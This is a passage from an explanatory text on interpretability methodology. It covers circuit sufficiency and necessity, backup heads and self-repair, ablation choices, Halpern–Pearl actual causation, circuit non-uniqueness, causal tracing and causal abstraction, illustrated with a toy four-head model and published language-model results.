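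Completeness also covers necessity. If $K$ is the whole circuit, the formula compares an empty circuit with the model after all 26 heads are ablated, and a small difference means that the rest of the model cannot do the task. Chang and Bergen point out that a complete circuit must therefore be both sufficient and necessary. They also note that checking completeness is often intractable, and the 26 heads here have about 67 million subsets. Wang's team instead searched for subsets that would violate completeness and found the large discrepancies described earlier. The circuit is sufficient to a stated degree on the team's prompts, but the evidence counts against its completeness.

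Minimality allows backup heads into a circuit because it only requires that removing a head make a difference after some set of other heads, $K$, has been removed, even if removing it from the intact circuit does no harm. Head B qualifies with $K = \{A\}$, because removing B after A lowers the score by 2.4. Head C never makes a difference of more than 0.1, so requiring any larger difference excludes it. That leaves A, B and D as the best circuit for the four-head model. This circuit scores 3.9, the same as A and D alone, but its score stays within 0.1 of the full model's whichever of its heads we remove from both.

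Eight of the 26 heads in the GPT-2 small circuit are backups, which matter mainly when other heads are missing. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, a web page that grades the circuit against criteria from several sciences, calls the circuit's minimality "complicated" for this reason. A description of what runs on an ordinary prompt would leave the backups out, but anyone trying to disable the behaviour would have to disable them too.

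### Backups and counterweights

Researchers soon found similar compensation elsewhere and called it self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) summarises the early studies. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described compensation between whole layers in the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla and named it the Hydra effect. (The size of B's response is modelled on their estimate of 0.7.) They also found late perceptron layers that lower the score of whichever token the model currently favours.

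Rushing and Nanda later traced part of self-repair to two sources other than backup heads. The first is the network's rescaling of the residual stream. Removing a head can shrink the stream, and the rescaling then enlarges every remaining contribution. If the stream shrinks by 10%, each contribution grows by about 11%. The second is a small number of neurons that normally help erase the leading answer but do so less after the ablation, an effect they called anti-erasure.

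*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that the opposition seen in self-repair experiments is already present in the intact model, as a standing link between components that push for an answer and others that push against it. Suppose head P adds 5.0 to the answer's score and head Q always adds −0.4 times whatever P adds, so that together they contribute 3.0. Silencing P removes both its 5.0 and Q's −2.0, so the score falls by 3.0. Anyone expecting a loss of 5.0 would think the model had repaired 2.0 of the damage, but no component compensated for the loss of P, and Q's opposition disappeared only because it depends on P's output.

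On the Mary-and-John task, seven of the heads that the method could reach behaved as its model of counterweights predicts. Wang's team had also found backup heads on this task. When they ablated the name movers, the backup heads engaged and the negative name movers opposed the correct name less. But a total effect smaller than the direct effect doesn't by itself show that a model has a backup. Silencing the suspected component in the intact model helps distinguish the two cases, because the score rises if the component is a counterweight and stays the same if it is a pure backup like B.

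The distinction hardly matters for a necessity claim, which depends only on the score that remains after the ablation, but it matters a great deal for sufficiency. A circuit containing P but not Q would score 5.0 where the full model scores 3.0, a faithfulness of 167%. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same difficulty with negative heads, which can make an incomplete circuit appear to recover the behaviour fully, and call it an unsolved problem.

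Finding the backups requires removing the main heads first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on the eight documented backups in GPT-2 small. It compared two rankings of heads, one by the effect of ablating each head in the intact model and the other by how much that effect grows once the three main name movers are removed. The AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, was 0.60 for the first ranking, little better than the 0.50 expected by chance, and 0.94 for the second. The conditional method depends on knowing which heads to remove first, and the eight backups come from the original study, so the result measures how well the method recovers heads that researchers already knew about.

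### Changing the ablation method

The 87% for the indirect-object circuit also depends on mean ablation. Mechanistic Validity reports that when Miller and colleagues re-examined the circuit in 2024, its faithfulness fell below 50% under some other methods. It still counts the circuit as both necessary and sufficient, but notes that both verdicts depend on the method. It also lists 87% as the fall in the logit difference when the circuit is removed, which is a different quantity. In the four-head model, for example, A keeps 75% of the score when it runs alone, but removing it lowers the score by only 15%.

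A small change to the four-head model shows how the score of an unchanged circuit can vary so much. The circuit is A alone, B and C are silenced, and D writes 0.9 on the clean input, an average of 0.6 over a set of reference sentences, and −0.3 on one other sentence.

| What replaces D's output | Score | Share of the intact 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3.0 | 75% |
| D's average | 3.6 | 90% |
| D's output on the other sentence | 2.7 | 67.5% |

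At a pass mark of 80%, A is sufficient only under mean ablation. When D is set to its average, it still pushes towards the right name on every prompt, which raises the circuit's score. Setting D to its value from the other sentence makes it push towards the wrong name, which lowers the score through interference that would not arise in ordinary use.

Replacement values can also fall outside the range a component normally produces. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* treats each replacement as a dose, measured on a scale set by how the component's output differs between paired inputs. It plots the doses from zero and mean ablation against the range seen in normal runs. If a replacement lies far outside that range, a failure may reflect the model's reaction to an abnormal value more than the loss of information.

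Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer replacement values from corrupted prompts, partly because these values tend to keep activations closer to normal. But no method is right for every claim. Mean ablation suits a claim about information that varies between prompts, and zero ablation suits a claim about deleting a component. If a circuit passes under one method and fails under another, calling it "sufficient" is accurate only if we name the method it passed under.

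### Sufficient sets relative to task and tolerance

Whether a circuit counts as sufficient depends on many choices, so one could map how the answer changes with those choices instead of looking for a single sufficient circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest looking at the trade-off between a circuit's size and the performance it recovers. They think recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. Small circuits can also perform very badly. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), automated searches kept 5% of the connections in GPT-2 for several variants of the indirect-object task, and with one search method no circuit's faithfulness exceeded 0.42 on any variant.

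*ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) formally defines sufficiency for simulated nervous systems built from connectomes, maps of the connections between an animal's neurons. For a given task, the family of sufficient sets contains every set of neurons for which the average loss of performance is at most ε and the share of failed runs is at most ρ. Tightening either tolerance shrinks the family.

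The four-head model has such a family too. This table lists the smallest sets that pass in isolation at each mark, along with the heads that are individually necessary:

| Pass mark | Smallest sufficient sets | Individually necessary heads |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | A; B | none |
| 3.2 | A and D; B and D | D |
| 3.6 | A and D | A, D |
| 4.0 | A, C and D | A, C, D |

If adding a component never lowers the score, the necessary heads are those that appear in every sufficient set. This can fail when there are negative heads, because adding one can lower the score. "A is sufficient but not necessary" means little without the threshold score, since in the table A is necessary but not sufficient at a threshold of 3.6.

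Mahdavi and colleagues' main test case is a published 4,604-neuron simulation of fruit fly walking. Earlier researchers had reduced it to 148 neurons: one that receives the stimulus, 144 motor neurons and three interneurons between them. Mahdavi and colleagues always keep the stimulus and motor neurons, because otherwise a search could pass the test by removing the neurons that define the task. So "148 neurons are sufficient" means that the three interneurons are sufficient given the other 145.

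They ran the reduced circuit with 32 new draws of the simulator's random parameters. The circuit kept up a walking rhythm in all 32, with an average loss of 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, within their tolerance of 0.05. Removing any one of the three interneurons raised the loss to 0.912 and stopped the rhythm in every draw. Each interneuron is therefore necessary within this circuit, though the team did not test every set of 147 neurons in the full simulation.

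Loosening the tolerance to 0.10 allowed other circuits of 148 or 149 neurons. For example, a fourth interneuron could replace one of the three at a loss of 0.078. Changing the task changed the circuit even more. The best circuits found for two tasks on the same model had 155 and 149 neurons, and they shared only three of the 11 optional neurons that appeared in either.

Averaging causes the same problem here as it does for PN. The 148-neuron circuit lost 0.332 in its worst draw, so it would fail a standard that required every draw to stay within 0.05. Adding the fourth interneuron cut the worst loss to 0.004. That neuron is therefore necessary by the stricter standard but not by the average, at least among the circuits tested. These results come from a simulator and are not claims about what a living fly needs.

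They also offer a number that tells AND from OR. If $D$ is the damage from removing a set of components, the interaction between $i$ and $j$ is

$$\gamma_{ij} = D(\varnothing) + D(\{i,j\}) - D(\{i\}) - D(\{j\})$$

For heads A and B, with damage measured as the fall in the logit difference, this is 0 + 3.0 − 0.6 − 0 = 2.4. A positive value means that removing both does more damage than the sum of removing each alone, as in an OR arrangement. Here it equals what B can write in A's absence. For the strongest pair in the walking circuit, γ was −0.89. Removing either neuron destroyed the rhythm, so removing the other as well did no further damage, as in an AND arrangement.

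## "Is responsible for" and "the circuit": claims of a main or only cause

"Head A is responsible for the behaviour" could mean that A is one of its causes, its largest cause, a necessary and sufficient cause, or its only cause. A different result would refute each of these claims. In the four-head model, where the behaviour counts as present when the logit difference is at least 2.0, some of the claims are true of A and others are false.

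| "A is responsible" means that A is | Refuting outcome | Result for A |
|---|---|---|
| a cause | the behaviour doesn't depend on A under any permitted change to the other heads | not refuted: with B held at 0, silencing A lowers the score from 4.0 to 1.0 |
| the largest cause | another head has a larger effect by the stated measure | not refuted for direct effects (D has 0.9, A has 3.0), refuted for total effects (D has 0.9, A has 0.6) |
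| necessary and sufficient | the behaviour survives without A, or fails when only A runs | refuted: the score without A is 3.4 |
| the only cause | another head also passes the test for a cause | depends on which changes the test permits |

Whether a head is "a cause" or "the only cause" depends on which changes to the other heads are allowed, so both terms need a more exact definition.

### Actual causes

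Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, define when one event was an actual cause of another in a particular case. The obvious test, whether the outcome would have failed to occur without the cause, gives the wrong answer in cases of pre-emption such as Suzy's and Billy's rocks. Halpern and Pearl instead ask whether the outcome depends on the cause once we change some of the surrounding circumstances. Their preliminary definition, which they describe as very close to the final one, has four steps:

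1. Check that the cause and the outcome both occurred.
2. Divide the remaining variables into those that carry the cause's influence to the outcome and those that don't. Look for a setting of the variables that don't carry it under which changing the cause would prevent the outcome.
3. Return the cause to its actual value, apply all or only some of those settings, and check that the outcome still occurs. It must also occur if we put any of the variables that carry the influence back to their actual values.
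4. Remove anything from the cause that the test doesn't need. Otherwise "throwing a rock and sneezing" would also be a cause of the broken bottle.

A passes. With B held at 0, silencing A lowers the score to 1.0, and switching A back on returns it to 4.0.

To test B, we can add a variable for whether B is in working order. If we silence A, disabling B lowers the score from 3.4 to 1.0, so B passes step 2. But step 3 also requires the behaviour to persist when B is in working order and we reset its output to the actual value of 0. With A silenced, the score is then 1.0, so B fails. Billy's throw fails in the same way, because his rock never hit the bottle.

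Whether C and D are causes depends on which activation values we allow. If each head can only be fully on or off, neither is a cause, because the other heads' combined score is never close enough to 2.0 for C or D to make the difference. A is then the only cause. But real activations can take intermediate values. If we set A to 1.05 and hold B at 0, the score is 2.05 with C and 1.95 without it, so C becomes a cause. A similar setting makes D one too. With no limits on the settings, "is a cause of" is almost as easy to satisfy as the weakest reading of "is involved in".

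Halpern and Pearl accept that the same event can be a cause in one model and not in another. They think the argument should be about which model better represents the situation. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refinement that also considers which circumstances are normal or typical. For a network, a natural restriction would be to allow only values that a head produces for ordinary inputs.

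The definition also covers only single cases, such as whether A caused the right answer on one prompt. A circuit claim usually covers many prompts, so the researcher would have to repeat the test and report how often A passes.

### Degrees of responsibility

If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, every voter is a cause of the victory under this definition, just as each of the six winning voters is in a 6–5 result. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, distinguish the two cases by giving each cause a degree of responsibility:

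$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Here $k$ is the smallest number of other variables whose values must change before the outcome depends on the cause. Anything that isn't a cause has degree 0. In the 6–5 election each winning voter has degree 1, because switching that one vote would change the result. In the 11–0 election five others must switch first, so each voter has degree 1/6.

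The degree also distinguishes OR from AND arrangements, which the definition of a cause does not. If two arsonists each drop a match in a forest, both are causes of the fire in either arrangement, but each has degree 1/2 if one match would have been enough (OR) and degree 1 if the fire needed both (AND).

In the four-head model, A has degree 1/2 if we count disabling B first as a change. But B already writes 0 in the intact run, so holding it at 0 changes no value. If we count only changed values, $k$ is 0 and A's degree is 1. Chockler and Halpern get the same two answers for Suzy. Her degree is 1 in a model that can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. It returns to 1/2 if we rule out as unreasonable a case in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's perfectly accurate throw misses.

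A researcher can easily create the equivalent case in a network by freezing B, so the choice of degree depends on the claim. A degree of 1/2 fits a claim about a network whose other heads are free to respond, and 1 fits a claim about what A did with the other heads held as they were.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in GPT-2, with three connections that matter for the Mary-and-John task. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or 99.9%, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between the two names. Each connection therefore has degree 1/2 for the model's overall success, because that success depends on it only after one of the others is removed.

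A high degree of responsibility doesn't imply a large effect. When we allow intermediate values, C has degree 1/2 because only A has to change, although C writes just 0.1. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) raises a related objection with an example in which two smallest groups are responsible for an outcome, one made up of players 1 and 3 and the other of players 2 and 3. All three players have degree 1/2, even though player 3 belongs to both groups. If those are the only ways to bring about the outcome, the Shapley value gives player 3 two thirds of the credit and the others one sixth each. The Shapley value is better suited to a claim about the largest cause, although the degree is easier to compare across models.

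Chockler (2016) says in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the degree of responsibility matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. If so, some readers will take "A is responsible" to mean that A had no backup, which is false in the four-head model.

### What "the" adds to "circuit"

"The circuit for this task" normally implies that there is only one, as "the capital of France" does. To refute that claim, a researcher needs to find a second circuit that passes the same tests and isn't the original with a few parts added.

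Authors can reply that they meant only the circuit they found. "The" often refers back to something already mentioned, as in "We found a circuit of 26 heads. The circuit includes eight backups." *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) makes this reading explicit. It defines a circuit as a sparse set of components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and states that this definition intentionally depends on the method.

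The reply is weaker when authors write "the circuit" before they have found one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from the literature, including a 2024 paper that announces a search for "the circuit responsible for computing this task". The phrase has nothing to refer back to, so using it assumes that there is a single such circuit to find. Wang and colleagues wrote "a circuit" in the title of their indirect-object paper and "discover the circuit" in the text.

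### Every circuit in a small network

Méloux and colleagues tested that assumption in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways.

The circuit-first search tried every subset of the network, ran each on its own, and kept those with perfect accuracy. It then looked for every consistent way of treating the remaining neurons as logic gates such as AND or OR. The algorithm-first search started from a logical formula for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched its intermediate steps. For a perfect match, every interchange intervention had to change the network's output as the formula predicted.

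In the main example, the circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The algorithm-first search covered only two formulas. Both matched perfectly, in a combined 159 different ways. In another network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 formulas their rules allowed, and four fitted.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks in which a search found nothing. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match between a formula and a group of neurons.

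These totals probably overstate how many substantially different explanations there are. For one circuit, Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations, two of which differ only in what the last neuron would do if both of its inputs were 0. Under both interpretations, no input to the network produces that combination. An intervention that forced both values to 0 could show which interpretation was right, so a stricter test would shorten the list. It would not remove the 85 circuits, because they differ in which neurons and connections they include.

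XOR also has only four possible inputs, so many solutions can fit them. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose, up to four. A network that has to use its neurons for more tasks may allow fewer explanations of each. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

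Méloux and colleagues conclude that current criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation. In their experiments, choosing the sparsest circuit didn't narrow the candidates to one, and they doubt that having one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation. They suggest either no longer requiring uniqueness and judging explanations by whether they help us predict and control the network, or adopting stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

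### Alternative circuits in language models

Researchers can run a circuit search repeatedly and compare the results, although nobody can list every circuit in a language model. Makou and colleagues ran repeated searches on a copying task in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model reads five words followed by a target word and ten unrelated words, then sees the first five again and has to produce the target. The team varied how common the words were and extracted 75 circuits by removing connections that had little effect on the output.

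The circuits differed between common and rare words, but they also differed between repeated searches on equally common words. Connections found for only one frequency range helped in the others too. The differences are therefore weak evidence that the models process common and rare words differently. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search samples from an equivalence class, a set of structurally different circuits that do the same job.

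Finding no functional difference is informative only if the test could have found one. The team therefore trained six small models to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the same procedure detected the difference. In the copying experiment, the procedure had an 80% chance of detecting a circuit's advantage on its own frequency range if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

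Chen and colleagues looked for dissimilar circuits by penalising each new search for reusing connections from earlier ones. For the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, they found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96. With everything else set to zero, each circuit scored the right name higher than the wrong one on every prompt. Across 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues argue that a circuit found in this way is one valid realisation among many and that researchers shouldn't call it *the* mechanism.

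Chen and colleagues also say that these alternatives, unlike backup heads, are active in normal operation. Running a circuit in isolation can't establish this, since head B also passes that test even though it writes nothing in the intact model. The two circuits also don't seem independent, because removing the smaller one lowers the model's accuracy to 46% even though all but 96 of the larger one's connections remain. The three-connection path gets 86.7% of answers right on its own, but it runs through a head that Wang and colleagues had found to push against the right name in the intact model. Chen and colleagues have good evidence that many circuits can do the task, but weaker evidence that the model uses all of them.

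The number of alternatives also depends on how much of the behaviour a circuit must reproduce. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their combined connections when they only had to pick the right name, but 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The phrase "the circuit" is therefore easier to defend for a fully specified behaviour than for a single choice between two names.

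Another problem is that one task name can cover several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared circuits for 136 pairs of task variants, such as active and passive versions of the same sentences, across four tasks and three models. A circuit found on one variant often failed on the other. In all three models, there were pairs of indirect-object variants where each variant's circuit failed on the other. These circuits aren't interchangeable, so they don't belong to one equivalence class for the whole task.

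### Whether uniqueness matters

A researcher who only wants to predict the model's answers may not need a unique circuit. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

But circuits that lead to the same predictions for one test can lead to different predictions for another. In the four-head model, A and B each pass the 2.0 mark alone. Someone who believed that A was solely responsible for the behaviour would expect silencing A to remove it, while someone who credited B would expect no loss. The score actually falls to 3.4, so silencing A distinguishes two circuits that the isolation test does not. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives a formal criterion for when two interpretations are equivalent, and proves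 that similarity between networks' internal representations can help describe this equivalence.

A claim about an equivalence class of circuits can be as testable as a claim about a unique circuit if it names the inputs, metric, tolerance and interventions on which the circuits should agree. For example, the claim "These circuits are interchangeable on all four word-frequency ranges, to within 3 percentage points of accuracy" would be false if one of them failed on rare words.

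Someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs a claim that covers every circuit in the class, and a single undiscovered circuit would refute that claim.

### Facts "stored in" a layer

Researchers who say that a fact "is stored in" certain layers are also claiming a main or only location for it. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of denoising, to find where language models store facts. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, such as "the Colosseum", until the model was unlikely to name the right city. They then restored the clean activations at one place at a time. Restoring perceptron outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, was especially effective at recovering the right answer. They argued that these perceptrons store facts, and changed individual facts by editing the weights of a single perceptron.

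If tracing finds where a fact is stored, it should also show where to edit it. Hase and colleagues tested this in 2023 and found that tracing results gave almost no guidance on which layer to edit. Editing often worked well in layers where tracing had found little.

This refutes the claim that tracing identifies the best layer to edit. It doesn't by itself refute the claim that the fact is stored where tracing points, because an edit can override information from elsewhere. In the four-head model, C normally contributes only 0.1, but forcing it to write −5.0 would bring the score to −1.1 and make the model rank the wrong name above the right one. That wouldn't show that C had stored the right answer.

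Tracing doesn't establish storage either. A stored fact has to be in the network's weights, which persist between prompts, but tracing restores activations, which the network recomputes for each prompt. As with the "Prize" neuron, the restored activation may only be passing on information from earlier layers. To test whether a layer stores a fact, a researcher could replace the weights there said to hold it and check whether the model loses that fact but keeps others. If the model could still state the fact, the claim that it is stored only there would be false.

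Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that the importance of the name's last token in GPT-2 XL varied with the metric and the corruption method, which is another reason for caution. Mueller suggests that redundant causes, and components that affect later components without changing the output, may partly explain why the places tracing finds aren't the best ones to edit.

"Mediates" is a better verb than "is stored in" for what causal tracing measures. A component mediates an effect if a change in the input affects the output by changing that component. The claim must therefore specify the input change, which "is stored in" leaves out. The amount mediated is the indirect effect of that change through the component. Copying head A's corrupted value into the clean run lowers the score by 0.6, or 15% of the effect of corrupting the input. Copying A's clean value into the corrupted run raises the score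 from 0 to 3.0, or 75% of the effect of restoring the input. Because these amounts differ, a writer should give the direction along with the amount. The claim would be false if patching the component moved the output by less than a stated minimum.

A component can mediate an effect without being its main or only cause, or the place where the model stores a fact. The complete residual stream after any layer trivially mediates the whole effect of any change to the input, because everything that later layers receive passes through it. "Mediates" is more informative when the claim is about a smaller part, such as one layer's perceptron at one token: "On these prompts, restoring this perceptron's output at the last token of the name recovers 30% of the lost logit difference."

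## "Implements": what causal abstraction requires

If a component mediates an effect, the output depends on something the component carries, but "mediates" leaves open what that is. "Implements" is more specific. A network implements an algorithm only if its parts hold the algorithm's intermediate values and pass them on as the algorithm does.

A network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, might start with a and b or with b and c. Silencing one site in the network, such as a group of neurons, may make the total wrong. In a corrupted run where only b has changed, restoring the site's clean value may make the total right again. If both happen, the site is necessary, and sufficient when restored, but either order of addition is still possible. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) make the similar point that ablation can show whether a network uses a concept but not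 how.

### The matching condition

Causal abstraction is a relation between a simple causal model and a more detailed one, in this case a neural network. Geiger and colleagues define it in terms that amount to four steps:

1. Write the algorithm as a causal model, with a set of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for computing each variable from the others. To add a and b first, the model needs three inputs, an intermediate variable s = a + b, and an output t = s + c.
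2. Align the model with the network. Give each variable its own group of neurons, without overlaps, and set aside the neurons that the algorithm leaves out. For each group, specify which activations stand for which value of the variable.
3. Pair the interventions. Fixing a whole group of neurons corresponds to fixing the variable at the value those activations stand for.
4. Check that paired interventions have matching results.

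Write L for the network, H for the simple model, i for an intervention on the network, ω(i) for its partner in the simple model, and τ for the translation from activations to values. The matching condition is

$$\tau\bigl(\text{run}(L_i)\bigr) = \text{run}\bigl(H_{\omega(i)}\bigr)$$

Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the simple model with it. If this holds for every paired intervention, the simple model is an abstraction of the network.

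In practice, researchers use interchange interventions. They run the network on a base input but replace the activations of one group of neurons with those from a source input. This is activation patching in which the simple model predicts what the output should become. The source run also determines which value the activations represent. If the group is supposed to represent a + b, its activations on the source input (4, 5, 7) must represent 9. If the same activations also occur on an input where a + b is 10, the alignment fails, and no patching is needed to show this.

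In a small network, one can check every case. Geiger and colleagues built one by hand for a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The algorithm compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results. Three possible shapes in four positions give 81 inputs. Patching either intermediate result alone therefore involves 6,561 combinations of base and source, and patching both from separate sources involves 531,441. The network satisfies the matching condition in every case.

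The strength of an "implements" claim depends on how many intermediate steps the algorithm specifies. Bubble sort, for example, sorts a list by repeatedly comparing neighbouring items and swapping any that are out of order. One causal model of bubble sort includes every comparison, a second includes only the list after each pass through it, and a third includes only the unsorted and sorted lists. A network that implements the first also implements the other two, but any network that sorts correctly implements the third. Saying that a network "implements a sorting algorithm" may therefore imply nothing about its internal parts.

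### Adding three numbers

Let the base input be (1, 2, 3), which adds up to 6, and the source input (4, 5, 7). We run the network on the base input but copy one site's activations from the source run. If the site holds the sum of the first two numbers, it now holds 9, and the network adds the base input's 3 to get 12. If it holds the sum of the last two, it now holds 12, and the network adds 1 to get 13. If the network doesn't use the site, the answer is still 6.

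A single pair of inputs isn't enough to identify what the site holds. The table lists more possibilities and adds a second source input:

| What the site holds | Output with source (4, 5, 7) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| b | 9 | 10 |
| c | 10 | 12 |
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 13 | 16 |
| a + c | 13 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 16 | 19 |

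With the first source, an output of 13 could mean the site holds either b + c or a + c. The second source distinguishes these two sums, and it also distinguishes a from b.

A network can match the algorithm perfectly without having done the first addition by the time it reaches the site. Suppose the site carries a and b in two separate neurons, and a later layer adds all three numbers at once. Copying both neurons from the first source gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as the algorithm predicts. The definition allows this because many activation patterns can stand for the same value of s. A researcher could patch the neurons individually to find out whether the site holds one sum or two separate numbers. Patching only the neuron that carries a would give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

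### What a score of 85% means

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm in every case, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{interventions after which network and algorithm give the same output}}{\text{interventions tried}}$$

An IIA of 85% means that 85% of patches to the site had the effect the algorithm predicts, for this alignment and this selection of inputs. It doesn't mean that the network implements 85% of the algorithm.

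The score needs a baseline, because patching an unused site can also give the predicted output. With the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source (2, 1, 5), the first two numbers add up to 3 in both runs, so the algorithm predicts no change and an unused site passes. For one task, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs chosen so that the algorithm predicts a change half of the time. An unused site in an accurate network would score 50% on that test. If a working site scored 85% and failed only on pairs where the output should change, it would be right on just 70% of those pairs.

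The average also does not show which cases fail. One network might add a and b first for small numbers and use another method for large ones, while another might make occasional errors on numbers of every size. Both could score 85%, but the first implements the algorithm only for small numbers. Geiger and colleagues treat the score as one case of approximate abstraction, in which the researcher chooses how to measure a mismatch, which interventions to sample, and how to summarise the results. In IIA, an output of 11 instead of 12 counts as a complete failure, but it would count as a small error if we measured the numerical difference. Another definition they cite uses the largest mismatch instead of the average, which suits a claim about what the network always does.

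A rival algorithm could also score higher than 85%. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss a network that matches an algorithm except on a few inputs. A second algorithm that includes those exceptions would match perfectly, and strictly speaking the network implements that one. They think the first may still be the better explanation if it is simpler, or if the larger system treats the exceptions as errors and tends to correct them. Calling the remaining 15% "noise" similarly assumes that the exceptions can be left out of the explanation, and a higher score for a rival would count against that assumption.

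### Distributed alignment search

So far, each variable has had its own group of neurons, but trained networks often spread several variables across the same neurons. Geiger and colleagues give an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and an output of 1 only when both are 1. Two neurons encode the inputs as a point on a plane whose axes are tilted by 20 degrees:

| Input | First neuron | Second neuron |
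|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | −0.34 |
| (1, 1) | 1.28 | 0.60 |

Suppose the base is (0, 1) and we want to copy only the first input from the source (1, 0). The algorithm's input is then (1, 1), so the output should be 1. Copying the first neuron's value leaves both neurons at 0.94, which doesn't correspond to any input, and the output stays at 0. If we instead rotate the coordinates by 20 degrees, copy the first coordinate and rotate back, the neurons take the values for (1, 1) and the output is 1.

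Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and a different group of colleagues introduced in 2023, learns such a rotation. The researcher chooses the algorithm, the layer and the number of coordinates k that each variable will occupy. A matrix R rotates the layer's activations h, and $P_k$ selects the k coordinates to copy from the source:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + R^{\top} P_k R\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

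The rest of the network then runs as usual. Whenever the output differs from the algorithm's prediction, gradient descent adjusts R but not the network's weights. Afterwards the researcher measures IIA on input pairs that were not used in the search.

In a network trained on hierarchical equality, Geiger's group couldn't find separate sets of neurons that matched the algorithm's two comparisons, but a learned rotation revealed the comparisons. They note that the weights of such a network don't show whether it implements the algorithm.

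A learned alignment is weaker evidence than one chosen in advance, because the researcher has searched for the match they then report. How much weaker depends on how flexible the alignment is.

### Matching a network to any algorithm

A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter and colleagues allowed any reversible map from a layer's activations to a new set of coordinates. They prove that for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions, some map gives a perfect match under interchange interventions:

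- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite strings of text can.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so no information about the input disappears.
- At every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons in the right order to give every variable in the algorithm one of its own, with at least one to spare in each layer.
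- The network solves the task.

The last condition limits what "any algorithm" means. The theorem implies that a network that adds implements every method of adding that fits inside it, not that it also implements multiplication.

The proof works because a sufficiently complicated map can act as a lookup table. Every input still produces different activations at each layer, so the map can put a + b in one coordinate and encode the full input in the others. If the 3 in that coordinate is replaced with 9, the reversed map looks up the combination "sum of 9, base input (1, 2, 3)" and returns activations that make the network output 12. Another map would do the same for b + c, making the network output 13. In both cases the map computes the answer, and the network may never compute either partial sum. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting, since the map needs complete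 information about both the activations and the network.

They then tested whether such maps can be learned. The clearest test used two algorithms that always give the same answer. One, And-Or-And, checks whether "x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄" or "x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆". The other, And-Or, checks whether x₃ = x₄ and whether at least one of the other two equalities holds. Sutter's team trained some networks to use the first algorithm and others to use the second, so they knew the right answer. The approximate scores from the second layer were:

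| Network trained to use | Algorithm tested | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | 100% | 100% |
| And-Or-And | And-Or | 75% | almost 100% |
| And-Or | And-Or | 100% | 100% |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | 65% | 100% |

Linear maps identified the algorithm that each network had learned, while non-linear maps barely distinguished between the two algorithms. The test somewhat favours linear maps, because training had put the algorithm's values in specific neurons.

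Sutter's team also tried the maps on networks that could not do the task. On hierarchical equality, non-linear maps scored over 80% even on untrained networks with random weights. On sentences like the Mary-and-John ones, the team tested an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained versions of four Pythia models, which had 31 million to 410 million parameters. They also matched it, though less well, to the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learned the task.

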